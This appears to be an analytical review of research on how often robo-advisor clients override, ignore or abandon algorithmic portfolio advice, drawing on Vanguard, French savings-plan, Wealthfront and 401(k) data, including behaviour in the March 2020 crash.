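The average share of stocks rose slightly, but clients' allocations became less spread out. The middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% in stocks before joining, and between 40% and 85% afterwards. Fund fees fell by more than half, but most clients saved less on them than they paid Vanguard for the advice, which cost up to 0.30% a year.

Rossi and Utkus estimate that clients saved about six hours a year on managing their investments, time worth roughly $450. Clients logged in more often than before, but for quick checks on how much they had. These checks still gave them chances to notice what the algorithm was doing.

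We can't infer from the size of these changes that clients rarely overrode the algorithm. The sample includes only people who accepted a plan, so it leaves out those who heard the adviser's explanation and declined. Rossi and Utkus say in a footnote that clients who joined could ask their adviser to change their positions. They didn't observe these requests, but write that "anecdotally, they do not happen often".

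This dataset therefore gives no rate of allocation changes. "Not often" could mean that 1% of clients ask for a change each year, or 10%. Clients could also have raised most of their objections before joining, when they discussed the plan with an adviser. In that case, later requests would be rare partly because clients had already changed the recommended allocation. The data do record who left the service, but leaving is much more drastic than asking for fewer stocks.

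### Algorithm aversion

One psychological explanation for why people reject a computer's advice is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than a human. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

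Their 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a remedy. Participants had to predict how well real high-school students had done on a standardised maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

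A second experiment varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Just under half chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could. It made little difference whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones on average, because more of them used the model.

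The finding is popular in the robo-advice industry. Amundi's *How can human-robot interactions benefit financial decision making* states that giving users control builds trust even when the changes they can make are severely restricted. Amundi sells a service of this kind. Bianchi makes a similar point about control in *Do robots make us better investors?*, an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, where he works.

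If the same thing happens with portfolios, a service with a high override rate could also have more people relying on its algorithm. Suppose 1,000 people consider a robo-advisor that doesn't let them change the recommended profile, and 320 sign up, the same share that accepted the unalterable model. With an adjustable profile, 760 sign up and 45% of them change it, as in the French experiment. The second service has a 45% override rate, but 418 of its clients hold exactly the recommended portfolio, compared with 320 at the first. These numbers come from very different settings, so the example is only an illustration.

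There are good reasons to doubt that investors behave like the laboratory participants. A maths score has a correct answer, and participants could see that the model was a useful but imperfect guide to it, whereas the right share of stocks depends partly on what the client wants. The adjustments in the laboratory were also small, but many French clients moved from 70% stocks to 100%. Clients who can change an algorithm's main output that much may keep trusting it even if it has little influence on how much risk they take.

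The French results also fit algorithm aversion rather poorly. A client who switches from profile 8 to profile 10 disagrees about the amount of risk but still gives the money to a robo-advisor, so apparently doesn't object to letting software manage it. Returning users accepted the recommendation less often, which could be a sign of aversion if they had seen the algorithm do badly, but they may equally have come back knowing which profile they wanted.

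Boulu-Reshef and colleagues' experiment more directly challenges another common remedy, making the algorithm easier to understand. It doesn't test whether control attracts clients, because both groups had the "Modify" panel. To test that, researchers would have to remove the panel for a random half of visitors and count how many in each group signed up.

D'Acunto and colleagues argue that letting clients authorise every trade may help overcome algorithm aversion, but may also lead them to trade too much. In their data, the clients who already had diversified portfolios paid more in trading fees after using the optimizer and earned no better returns.

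## How often do clients refuse or stop rebalancing?

Clients of the French savings-plan service rebalanced in about 44% of the months when it alerted them that their portfolios had drifted too far. During two market falls, they did so only 22.5% of the time. Most of those who didn't rebalance did nothing, so it is hard to tell whether they objected to the trade or never looked at it. No robo-advisor seems to publish a comparable figure for clients who switch off automatic rebalancing.

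### The French savings plans

The accounts that Bianchi and Brière studied hold employees' annual bonuses. Employees generally can't withdraw the money for five years, or until retirement, depending on the contract. They can move it between the funds on their employer's menu at any time for free, and the robo-advisor picks from the same menu. A client worried about falling stocks often couldn't withdraw the money, so the main ways to override the algorithm were to ignore its alerts or change the allocation.

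The monthly records run from January 2016, 19 months before the service launched, to June 2021. They cover the 14,635 people who had subscribed by November 2018, with 18,164 managed accounts between them, and a random sample of 20,000 people who started signing up but then declined. The researchers dropped anyone who never made a transaction, which left about 14,200 subscribers and 18,800 people who declined.

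People who sign up for a robo-advisor may be growing more interested in their investments anyway. Those who started signing up but declined had shown some of the same interest, but they are still an imperfect comparison because they presumably had reasons for declining and had more in their plans before the launch, about €21,000 on average compared with €14,100 for subscribers.

To compare the two groups, Bianchi and Brière worked out when people who declined would have received alerts. They used the portfolio each person held on completing the questionnaire as the target, then applied the service's rule to it. This gives an idea of how often similar people rebalance in similar markets when nobody emails them.

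### When the service sends an alert

The service sends an alert if, for at least one type of fund,

|current share − target share| > threshold

A portfolio can therefore trigger an alert by holding too much in bonds, even if its other holdings are close to target. The rule also uses an overall risk score for the portfolio. The thresholds are confidential.

The rule makes alerts more likely for some clients than others. The average account in the study held only 22% in stocks. With a five-point threshold, that account would trigger an alert only after stocks had fallen by about 27%, compared with 18.5% for a 60/40 portfolio. A client entirely in stocks would get no alert at all, because the portfolio would stay 100% stocks however far they fell. The responses in a crash therefore come disproportionately from people with mixed portfolios.

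Subscribers received alerts in 8.6% of months, or about one a year. They saw the proposed trade only after logging in.

### Acting on an alert and following the proposal

Clients rebalanced in about 44% of the months with an alert. When they rebalanced, they did what the algorithm proposed about 85% of the time. The 85% excludes the months when clients received an alert but didn't rebalance, so on its own it would make them seem more compliant than they were.

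Men were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than women to rebalance after an alert, but 1.7 points less likely to follow the algorithm's proposal when they rebalanced. Clients with larger accounts were also more likely to rebalance and less likely to follow the proposal. These differences are small, but they suggest that the two rates don't measure the same kind of trust.

Clients accepted between about 31% and 44% of proposals. Multiplying the two rates doesn't give the exact share, because the 85% covers every month in which a subscriber rebalanced, including months without an alert. Subscribers rebalanced in about 63,000 months, but only about 31,000 of those can have followed an alert (44% of roughly 70,600). The share is about 31% if clients ignored the proposal only in months with an alert, and 44% if they ignored it only in other months.

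The 44% may also understate how many clients eventually respond. The paper's formula counts an alert for every month an account's drift exceeds the threshold, so a client who does nothing can be counted again the next month, while a client who rebalances drops out. Suppose 100 clients cross the threshold, 60 rebalance that month, and the other 40 never do and stay over the threshold for two months. That makes 140 alerts and 60 rebalances, a response rate of 43%, although 60% of the clients acted. Clients who got an email on the last day of a month and acted a few days later could also be recorded as not responding that month.

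However, some clients who rebalanced would have done so without the email. In months when people who declined the service would have received an alert, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to rebalance than usual, presumably because the market had moved sharply. For subscribers, who did get the email, the increase was 29.5 points larger. Amundi describes this as a 29% increase in the probability of rebalancing, but the increase is in percentage points, which is much larger than a relative increase of 29%, such as from 10% to 13%.

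The alerts worked mainly by keeping subscribers' share in stocks from drifting further from its target. Between the month before an alert and the month after it, that share moved about half a percentage point closer to target on average, compared with other months. Among people who declined, it moved about four percentage points further away. When those people did rebalance, they tended to do the opposite of what the algorithm would have proposed.

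### Response rates in falling markets

Bianchi and Brière counted October to December 2018 and February to March 2020 as bear markets. In those five months, clients rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts, and after 48% at other times. The share who followed the proposal when they rebalanced hardly changed, with an estimated difference of 0.1 percentage points and a margin of error of about one point either way.

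The second rate includes clients who logged in without an alert, so it should have dropped if many subscribers had gone in to sell stocks against the algorithm's advice. It stayed stable, so clients who made changes during these falls were about as likely as before to do what the algorithm proposed.

The large drop in the first rate could have several causes. Alerts in a falling market generally propose buying stocks, while the 48% probably includes many proposals to sell them at a profit, since markets mostly rose over the period. People may find it easier to sell stocks that have risen than to buy stocks that have fallen, which could explain part of the drop. To separate this from the effect of a frightening market, the researchers would need to compare responses to proposals to buy stocks in calm and falling markets.

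The bear-market response rate also combines two quite different episodes. In late 2018 stocks fell over several months, while in 2020 they collapsed within a few weeks and France went into lockdown in mid-March. Bianchi and Brière don't give a separate rate for March 2020, so the 22.5% isn't a figure for that crash alone. Bear-market months seem to account for only about a sixth of all alerts, which is why the overall average is so close to the rate outside bear markets.

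### Refusal or inattention?

Amundi writes in its summary that buying was "undoubtedly more difficult" in falling markets, and Bianchi and Brière describe investors as reluctant to rebalance. Both descriptions suggest that clients considered the trade and held back, but the records could look the same if clients had not opened the email.

These clients weren't ignoring their accounts altogether. Subscribing was associated with 0.28 more logins a month, compared with an average of about one, and the increase was still 0.14 when the researchers excluded the month of joining. An alert added another 0.31 logins, relative to the change among people who declined.

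The increase in logins is almost the same size as the 29.5-point increase in rebalancing. If alerts had led many clients to log in and reject the proposal, logins should have risen noticeably more than rebalances. The similarity suggests that most clients who logged in because of an alert accepted the proposed trade or made another one, and that most clients who didn't rebalance never saw the proposal.

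This evidence is suggestive at best. Some clients log in several times before making a decision, and others would have logged in that month anyway and could have refused the trade then. The login figures are also per person, while the rebalancing figures are per account. A client may also have read the email, guessed that the algorithm wanted to buy more stocks, and decided not to log in. That would be a refusal, but the figures would not distinguish it from inattention.

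The email's content mattered, not just the fact that the company had contacted clients. Subscribers who hadn't completed a questionnaire required by regulators received a different alert, and it didn't bring their portfolios any closer to target.

The login data end in November 2018, so they don't show whether clients in March 2020 stayed away from their accounts or looked at the proposed trade and rejected it. They do cover the first two months of the 2018 market fall, but the researchers don't report separate results for that period. In an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), Bianchi says the service works less well in downturns, "when disciplined rebalancing matters most". A better reminder might help clients who weren't looking, but it would do little for those who had looked and disagreed.

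### The same advice with a different default

An experiment can get closer to an answer by giving people the same advice under both designs. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) had 742 people in the UK each manage an experimental portfolio for ten weeks, starting with £50. The researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. One group had no help. Another received a recommended portfolio each week, based on an earlier test of their attitude to risk. For the third group, the algorithm carried out the recommendation unless the participant overrode it.

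The researchers counted a portfolio as rebalanced in the right direction if the new mix was worth more to the participant, given their attitude to risk, than the mix they would have carried over from the previous week.

| Group | Weeks rebalanced in the right direction | Visited the platform in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 19% | 36% |
| Advice only | 40% | 42% |
| Automatic, with an override | 90% | 56% |

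In the other 10% of weeks, participants in the automatic group overrode the algorithm and ended up with a worse portfolio. More than half of them still visited the platform in the final week, so they weren't following the algorithm blindly. About two-thirds of visitors came to check or confirm the algorithm's choice, and the rest came to change it. If that split held in the final week, about 19% of the group overrode the algorithm that week.

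The 50-point difference between the advice-only and automatic groups comes mostly from what happens when a participant does nothing. This supports the view that many of the French alerts went unanswered because of inertia. But some participants in the automatic group probably accepted the advice out of inertia too, so the share who would have rejected it after thinking about it could be well above 10%.

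After a week in which every risky asset lost money, participants in the automatic group who visited the platform moved further from the recommended portfolio. The average increase was equivalent to someone who had been following the algorithm moving about 16% of their money from one asset to another. Lambrecht and colleagues found no clear change among active participants in the advice-only group. This analysis was exploratory, but the timing of the bad weeks was random, so it is reasonable to think that the losses caused the extra overrides.

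The advice-only result resembles the French one, in which clients who acted during a bear market followed the proposal about as often as before. A possible explanation is that people who dislike advice after a loss can ignore it when the trade needs their approval. When the algorithm trades by default, they have to act to stop it, so their objections appear in the data. If so, a stable acceptance rate among clients who act reveals little about what the others think. However, the experiment involved small sums and made-up assets, and one bad week in it isn't much like a crash in someone's retirement savings.

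### Switching off automatic rebalancing

Some automatic services let clients turn rebalancing off, though sometimes only in part. According to Betterment's *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* (2026), the company uses deposits, withdrawals and dividends to move a portfolio towards its target, and if that isn't enough, it sells some holdings to buy others. Clients can email customer support to stop these sales, but Betterment will still use deposits, withdrawals and dividends to rebalance.

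Betterment's auto-adjust feature, which makes portfolios more cautious over time, is separate from rebalancing, and clients can turn it off on the website. Betterment also turns it off whenever a client chooses an allocation other than the recommended one, so a count of accounts without auto-adjust would include both people who disliked the feature and people who wanted a different amount of stocks.

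Betterment itself may also postpone trades on days of extreme market conditions, and may disable automated rebalancing when it considers that to be in the client's interests. An account that didn't rebalance in a crash might therefore belong to a client who had opted out or to one who had never changed the settings. Betterment doesn't report how many clients are in either group.

The closest published figure on the use of an automation setting comes from M1, a US platform where investors choose their own target portfolios. According to M1's *What percentage of investors use automated investing?* (2026), 82.7% of its active investors had auto-invest turned on for at least one account at the end of March 2026. Auto-invest uses new cash to buy whatever is furthest below target.

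The other 17.3% did not necessarily switch off rebalancing, because auto-invest doesn't sell anything and some of those investors may never have turned it on. The 82.7% may also include people who turned it off in one account but not in another. M1's *How concentrated is the typical portfolio?* puts the figure at 82.8% two months later, but many people could have switched the feature on or off in between without changing the total much.

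### Retirement savers who leave target-date funds

US retirement accounts provide better evidence of how long people keep an automatic arrangement. Many 401(k) workplace plans offer target-date funds, which hold a mix of stocks and bonds, rebalance it, and make it less risky as a chosen retirement date approaches. Investors who don't want the rebalancing have to move their money out of the fund.

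Holden, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at 401(k) Plan Target Date Fund Investors’ Account Balance*, followed about 700,000 people who had all their 401(k) money in target-date funds at the end of 2016 and kept their accounts through 2022. The share still fully invested in these funds was 96% at the end of 2017 and fell to 93%, 91%, 88%, 86% and 85% over the next five years. That is an average loss of about 2.7% of the remaining investors a year. The share fell by three percentage points in 2020 and by two in both 2019 and 2021, but the numbers are rounded, so the real difference could be tiny.

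Even the 2.7% probably overstates how many people stop automatic rebalancing. Someone who puts a tenth of their money into another fund counts as having left, although the other nine-tenths is still rebalanced automatically. Only about 5% of people under 60, and 11% of those in their 60s, had moved entirely out of target-date funds by the end of 2022, and some of them may have moved into another product that rebalances automatically.

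Other features of the study also lower the estimate. Holden and colleagues had only year-end balances, so they would have missed anyone who left target-date funds in March 2020 and returned by December. They also excluded people who had left these funds before the end of 2016, and couldn't see people switch from one target-date fund to another with a different mix of stocks and bonds.

People who leave an automatic arrangement often want more stocks, even close to retirement. Among people in their 60s who moved away from a full target-date allocation, 47% raised their allocation to stocks by 20% or more, while 32% cut it by at least that much.

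These savers seem much more compliant than the French clients who left most of their alerts unanswered, but the comparison mostly reflects the defaults.

### The missing record

A robo-advisor could calculate the monthly switch-off rate from its settings log. It would divide the number of clients who turned rebalancing off during the month by the number who had it on at the start and could turn it off. The log would need to show who made each change, because the firm may also disable the feature. It would also need to show when clients turned rebalancing back on. Without those dates, a service where 300 clients opted out in March 2020 and 290 returned by June would report only 10 fewer clients with rebalancing on, which would hide almost all of the reaction to the crash.

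In an approval design like the French one, the firm could identify refusals by recording whether each client opened the alert email, logged in and saw the proposed trade, and whether they then accepted it, rejected it or left the page. The published data put a client who saw a proposal to buy stocks in March 2020 and clicked "no" in the same group as one who never opened the email, although only the first clearly refused.

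## How often do clients leave, and why?

Roughly 3% to 6% of clients left Vanguard's older hybrid service each year in the mid-2010s. They were more likely to leave when their portfolios had lost money, but even then only about six in 1,000 left in a given month. Whether clients left also depended on which human adviser they happened to get, although the advisers had almost no influence on the portfolios.

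A client can leave Vanguard's advice service without selling anything, by staying with the company and managing the money alone. Attrition therefore measures how many people stop delegating, not how many sell their stocks.

### Vanguard's hybrid service

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied about 50,000 clients of a large US hybrid robo-advisor. They don't name the company, but an earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), identifies it as Vanguard Personal Advisor Services and gives the study period as January 2014 to March 2018. Rossi and Utkus studied the same service, and both also worked on this project. Greig works at Vanguard. The study is still a working paper. According to Rossi's website, the *Journal of Finance* has asked the team to revise it.

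A year after joining the service, the average client was 64 and had been with Vanguard for more than 13 years. The median client had $478,929 in the service. These long-standing customers may be slow to leave, but they had managed their own investments before joining, so doing so again would have been less daunting for them than for a beginner.

US stocks mostly rose during these years. They fell in 2015, early 2016 and early 2018, but far less than in the crash of March 2020, which came two years after the data end.

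### Counting the clients who stay

Clients joined at different times, which makes it harder to calculate how many stay for three years. Someone who joined in January 2018 appears in the data for three months at most. Greig and colleagues handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical research:

S(t) = Π (1 − d/n)

S(t) is the share of clients still enrolled after time t. For each time at which anyone leaves, n is the number of clients enrolled and under observation just before, and d is the number who leave. Π means multiplying the results for all of these times up to t.

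Suppose 1,000 clients join and four leave in the first month. Another 96 joined so late that their records end there. Of the remaining 900, nine leave in the second month. The estimated share of clients who remain after two months is (1 − 4/1,000) × (1 − 9/900), or 98.6%. Subtracting the 13 leavers from 1,000 would give 98.7%, because that method counts the 96 clients as having stayed through the second month. The error is small here, but it would be much larger over three years if most clients had joined recently.

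Greig and colleagues calculated this separately for clients of advisers who tended to keep their clients ("high-retention") and clients of advisers who tended to lose them ("low-retention").

| | High-retention advisers | Low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Average loss per year over three years | 3.2% | 4.6% |

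Clients were most likely to leave around their first anniversary, when the annual rate was about 4.2% with a high-retention adviser and 6% with a low-retention one. By the third year the rates had fallen to 1.9% and 2.8%. Clients may have grown more comfortable with the service, or the ones who were likely to leave may already have gone.

Greig and colleagues also report average monthly quit rates of 0.346% and 0.473%, or 4.1% and 5.5% a year. These are somewhat higher than the survival estimates imply, and they don't reconcile the two, so the annual rate is better treated as a range than a precise number.

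### Which adviser a client gets

The adviser who explains the algorithm's plan to a new client also stays in touch afterwards. Vanguard assigned advisers based on who was free for the first call and had room for more clients, without trying to match them to particular clients. The assignment was therefore close to random, so researchers can estimate the adviser's effect on whether clients stay.

The clients in the two groups looked very similar before joining. Those who got a low-retention adviser were about a year older on average, and 62% of them were men, compared with 58% in the other group. The two groups' wealth, allocations and past returns were about the same.

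To classify the advisers, Greig and colleagues used a leave-one-out measure. For each client, they calculated

adviser's retention rate = other clients who stayed ÷ all other clients

where "other" means everyone assigned to that adviser except the client in question. Without this exclusion, each departure would lower the adviser's score, and the score would then appear to predict the departure.

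If an adviser has ten clients and two leave, the adviser's score is eight out of nine, or 89%, for a client who left and seven out of nine, or 78%, for a client who stayed. The slightly higher score for clients who left would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. This distortion shrinks as the number of clients grows. Greig and colleagues then split the advisers at the median score.

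At any given point after joining, clients with high-retention advisers were about 25% less likely to leave. The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for client characteristics and the week people left. It was similar for clients who had only had one adviser.

Another possible explanation is that low-retention advisers were better at persuading doubtful people to sign up, and that those people later left. If so, they should have added more clients than other advisers with a similar workload, but they generally didn't. Among the least busy tenth of advisers, the high-retention ones gained more clients (1.5 a month, compared with 0.8), and leaving out that tenth barely changed the results.

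The advisers don't seem to have kept clients by getting them better returns. Clients' returns depended on the share of their money in stocks and on the market. Beyond that, which adviser they had made practically no difference. Everyone in this comparison had an adviser, so it can't show how many would have left a service with no human contact.

### Leaving after a loss

Greig and colleagues estimated how a client's chance of leaving in a given month depended on past returns. In percentage points, their result is

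chance of leaving = 0.442 + 0.178 × L − 0.107 × H − 0.081 × L × H

L is 1 if the client's average return since joining is negative, and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the client has a high-retention adviser, and 0 otherwise. The last term allows the adviser's effect to be larger or smaller when the client has lost money.

For clients with low-retention advisers, a negative average return raises the monthly chance of leaving from 0.442% to 0.620%. The table shows this and the other combinations as leavers per 1,000 clients a month. It also includes a second version of the analysis that uses only the previous month's return.

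| Return | Low-retention advisers | High-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average since joining not negative | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Average since joining negative | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Last month not negative | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Last month negative | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The increase from 4.4 to 6.2 leavers per 1,000 clients a month is 40%, but that is fewer than two extra people. If those clients' average returns stayed negative for a full year, about 72 of every 1,000 would leave instead of 52.

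Clients of high-retention advisers reacted less to losses. They left about 29% more often when their average return since joining was negative, and a single bad month made almost no difference. The evidence that they reacted less is stronger for single-month returns. For the average return since joining, the difference between the two groups' reactions falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

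These estimates are a poor guide to how many clients leave in a crash. L records only whether a return was negative, so a client who is down 0.5% counts the same as one who is down 20%. If clients ignore small losses but panic at large ones, an average based mostly on small losses would greatly understate how many leave in a crash. If clients instead stay after a large fall because they hope for a recovery, it would overstate the number.

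The average return since joining also depends on when a client joined. In a market that mostly rises, clients with a negative average tend to be recent joiners, and the chance of leaving changes with time in the service regardless of returns. The link between negative averages and leaving may therefore partly reflect how long clients have been in the service. The one-month results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because both newer and longer-standing clients were more likely to quit after a bad month.

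Losses are also of very little help in predicting which clients will leave. Together with the type of adviser, they account for less than 0.02% of the variation in monthly quitting. Such figures are always low for rare events, but Vanguard clearly couldn't have used recent returns to identify the few clients who were about to leave.

### Meetings before and after a fall

Vanguard logged every meeting and call between clients and advisers. High-retention advisers spent an average of 133 minutes a year with each client, and low-retention advisers spent 115. The extra time came from meetings that advisers scheduled beyond the company's required regular check-ins. Clients in the two groups requested about the same amount of time.

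High-retention advisers spent more time with their clients than low-retention advisers did when markets were good, but less when markets were bad. Greig and colleagues conclude that contact works best before a fall, when it can build confidence, and that advisers who wait until clients are worried will lose some of them.

That is plausible, but we can't establish it from the logs. Vanguard assigned advisers to clients almost at random, but it didn't randomize how many meetings each adviser held. Advisers who call in quiet months may also explain things more clearly or be more likeable, and 18 minutes a year seems like little time to produce a 25% drop in departures. Vanguard could test the idea by having a random half of its advisers schedule an extra meeting in calm markets.

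Clients of low-retention advisers also spent more time on the service's website, about 467 minutes a year compared with 401. There was no such gap in the app, which clients seem to use mainly to check their balance. Greig and colleagues suspect that these clients spent the extra time looking for information their adviser hadn't supplied. Both groups logged in less when markets fell, but the drop was smaller among clients of low-retention advisers.

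### The reasons clients gave

More than 95% of the clients who left gave a reason in an exit interview. Excluding deaths, the answers fell into 43 categories. The most common was wanting to manage their own money, at 29%. Another 8% had moved their assets to a different company, and 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy.

The first and third reasons are fairly clearly overrides, since these clients either wanted to make the decisions themselves again or thought the algorithm was making the wrong ones. Together they make up 35% of the answers. With annual attrition of 3% to 6%, about 1% to 2% of all clients left each year for one of these two reasons. The true share of overrides is probably higher, because some of the 40 less common reasons and some of the transfers to other companies may also be overrides.

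Other clients leave for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. A client who leaves because the service is too expensive may be happy with the portfolio. Deaths could also account for some of the attrition in a group with an average age of 64, but Greig and colleagues don't say whether their figures include them.

Clients who left low-retention advisers were more likely to say that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the method, while those who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned costs and performance. Clients who left low-retention advisers were also 50% more likely to keep their account at Vanguard and run it themselves, which fits the reasons they gave.

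Clients might say they want to manage their own money because they feel confident after reading a few books, or because they are frightened and want to sell every stock in a falling market, which they can't do without taking back control. Greig and colleagues break the answers down by type of adviser but not by market conditions, so it isn't clear how many of the 29% left out of fear.

### A model of how clients learn

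Greig and colleagues built a model to explain why a loss might make a client leave and how an adviser could prevent it. In the model, clients don't know how good the algorithm is and learn about it from their returns. An adviser can help by making clients more confident about future returns or by making the service more valuable to them for other reasons, such as peace of mind or help with taxes.

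Clients start out believing that the algorithm will earn them 0.21 percentage points a month more than they would earn on their own. This was the actual average difference in the data. How firmly they believe it is expressed as a number of months, N, as if they had already watched the service perform for that long. After t months in the service, in which it beats the alternative by an average of r points a month, the belief becomes

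belief = (N × 0.21 + t × r) ÷ (N + t)

The larger N is, the less a run of bad months changes the client's mind.

The client then weighs up whether to stay. The value of staying depends on the belief and on u, the monthly benefit that has nothing to do with returns, measured as if it were extra return. The paper's appendix gives a simple approximation, which assumes that the client will invest for another 180 months on average:

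value of staying = 1.8 × (belief + u)

monthly chance of leaving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(value ÷ 0.201))

The 0.201 reflects how much chance and unrelated events affect people's decisions. Greig and colleagues chose it, along with N and u for each type of adviser, to match the observed survival rates over the first 15 months as closely as possible.

The next table applies their estimates to an invented example in which the service does one percentage point worse than the alternative every month for a year.

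| | Low-retention advisers | High-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence (N) | 140 months | 235 months |
| Monthly benefit apart from returns (u) | 0.396% | 0.421% |
| Belief at the start | 0.21 points | 0.21 points |
| Belief after the bad year | 0.11 points | 0.15 points |
| Chance of leaving at the start | 0.44% a month | 0.35% a month |
| Chance of leaving after the bad year | 1.02% a month | 0.59% a month |

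The starting rates are close to those Greig and colleagues observed. After the bad year, a client's chance of leaving more than doubles with a low-retention adviser and rises by about two-thirds with a high-retention one.

Confidence matters less than u for clients' welfare. In the model, switching from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of their wealth. Raising only u to the level that high-retention advisers provide is worth 8.9%, and raising only confidence is worth 0.4%.

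These values are hard to take literally. For the median client, 9.6% is about $46,000, which is a lot to pay for a somewhat more attentive adviser. The level of u is stranger still, because even with a low-retention adviser it equals about 4.8% of the client's wealth every year, on top of any improvement in returns, from a service that charged at most 0.30%.

The likely reason is that the model leaves out inertia. Very few clients leave, and the only possible explanation in the model is that they benefit greatly from staying. A client who hasn't thought about the service since signing up looks the same as one who values it highly. The French rebalancing data and the UK experiment both suggest that many people accept the default, which at Vanguard was to stay.

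The treatment of losses is also questionable. In the model, the client's alternative is an investment with a fixed return, so any market fall counts as evidence against the algorithm. But these clients held 56% of their portfolios in stocks before joining, so they would have lost money on their own too. A client who understood this would learn very little about the algorithm from a general market fall.

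One of the study's own results doesn't fit well with the idea that clients learn from returns either. If they did, newer clients should react more strongly to a bad month, because they have less experience to weigh it against. But among clients of low-retention advisers, a month of negative returns raised the monthly chance of leaving by nearly the same amount for newer clients (0.157 percentage points) as for longer-standing ones (0.139). The introduction to the 2025 version describes the adviser's effect as stronger for newer clients, but in the results, the adviser dampens the reaction to a bad month more for longer-standing ones.

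The model is still useful evidence that an adviser could reduce departures after a loss without changing anyone's portfolio or returns. It is much weaker evidence that the clients who stayed were better off for staying.

### Wealthfront's retention rate

Most large robo-advisors are private companies or small parts of much bigger ones, so they publish little about how many clients leave. Wealthfront, which listed its shares in December 2025, is an exception. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US-listed companies file with the SEC, reports client retention of over 95% in each of the financial years that ended in January 2025 and January 2026.

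That looks much like Vanguard's record, even though Wealthfront has no human advisers and its clients are mostly people born after 1980, with about $66,000 each on the platform. But the two companies' figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that human advisers make little difference.

Wealthfront counts a client as lost only after the balance across all of their accounts has been zero for 45 days in a row. Those accounts include its cash account, which works much like a bank account and holds nearly half of the platform's money. A client who sells an entire stock and bond portfolio and moves the proceeds into the cash account has completely overridden the algorithm, but Wealthfront still counts them as retained. It also counts someone who withdraws $50,000 and leaves $5 as retained. At Vanguard, by contrast, a client who stopped using the advice service counted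 as having left even if all the money stayed with the company.

Many Wealthfront clients may have held only cash accounts and so had no algorithm to override. Only 27% had started with either a cash or an investment account and then added the other. The company doesn't report a separate retention rate for clients with automated portfolios, which would be the figure to compare with Vanguard's.

"Over 95%" is also too vague to reveal a change. Attrition could have risen from 2.5% to 4.9% without changing the reported figure. Wealthfront began the second year with 1.21 million clients, so it could have lost up to about 60,000 and still reported "over 95%". A more precise number would have been useful because that year included the sharp fall in US stocks in April 2025.

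Wealthfront kept nearly all of its clients, but its net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) fell by 62%, from $17.7 billion to $6.7 billion. Wealthfront attributes this mainly to its cash accounts, which became less attractive as interest rates fell. A drop in net deposits may therefore have nothing to do with how a robo-advisor invests.

Wealthfront offers free instant withdrawals to eligible outside accounts at any hour, within limits. The company says that making withdrawals easy has led clients to deposit more and keep larger balances, but it gives no figures and has an obvious interest in saying so. Its claim resembles the laboratory finding that people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its forecasts.

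The company also says that its clients' commitment to passive investing reduces withdrawals when markets fall, but again gives no figure. The retention rate can't support that claim, because it would not have dropped when clients moved from stocks into the cash account during a fall.

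## Do overrides cluster in crashes such as March 2020?

Withdrawals from the French robo-advisor Yomoni roughly doubled in March 2020 compared with the two months before, to about one for every 100 clients. In US retirement plans, about 2% of people in target-date funds changed their investments in the first quarter of that year. Clients seem to override more often in a crash, but the great majority still don't, and the size of the increase depends a lot on which months are used for comparison.

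### Ratio and level

To test for clustering, researchers have to compare the override rate in a crash with the rate at the same service in calm markets. Two numbers summarise the comparison:

ratio = crash rate ÷ calm rate

increase = crash rate − calm rate

A crash can multiply the override rate while adding few overrides, so both the ratio and the absolute increase matter. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 clients normally close their accounts each month, and 8 do so in a crash. Closures quadruple, but the increase is only 6 per 1,000, and over 99% of clients stay. At another service, clients normally ignore 50% of rebalancing alerts, and in a crash they ignore 75%. That rate is only 1.5 times the normal one, but clients ignore 250 more of every 1,000 alerts.

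Companies usually publish the override rate during a crash without the normal rate for comparison. After stocks fell sharply in August 2015, a Betterment spokeswoman told ThinkAdvisor (2015) that customers had "behaved incredibly well", with less than 2% changing their allocation. Whether that is low depends on how many do so in an ordinary week. If a random 2% of customers changed their allocation every week, about 65% would do so at least once in a year. That seems far too high for a long-term investment service, so a rate close to 2% during such a short fall could easily be several times the normal rate.

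### US retirement accounts in early 2020

David Blanchett, Michael Finke and Jonathan Reuter found that in the first quarter of 2020, when markets crashed, 2.1% of US 401(k) investors in target-date funds changed their portfolios, compared with 16.6% of those who had chosen their own funds. The rate was below 2.1% among those whose employers had enrolled them by default in robo-advised managed accounts, where an algorithm picks each person's mix of the plan's funds.

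In an earlier report for Morningstar, Blanchett (2020) looked at 635,116 plan members and found that 5.6% had changed their allocation during the quarter. Stocks ended it down 20%, after being down more than 30% at one point, and the median account balance fell by 11.2%. (Blanchett worked for Morningstar's investment management arm, which sells managed accounts to retirement plans.)

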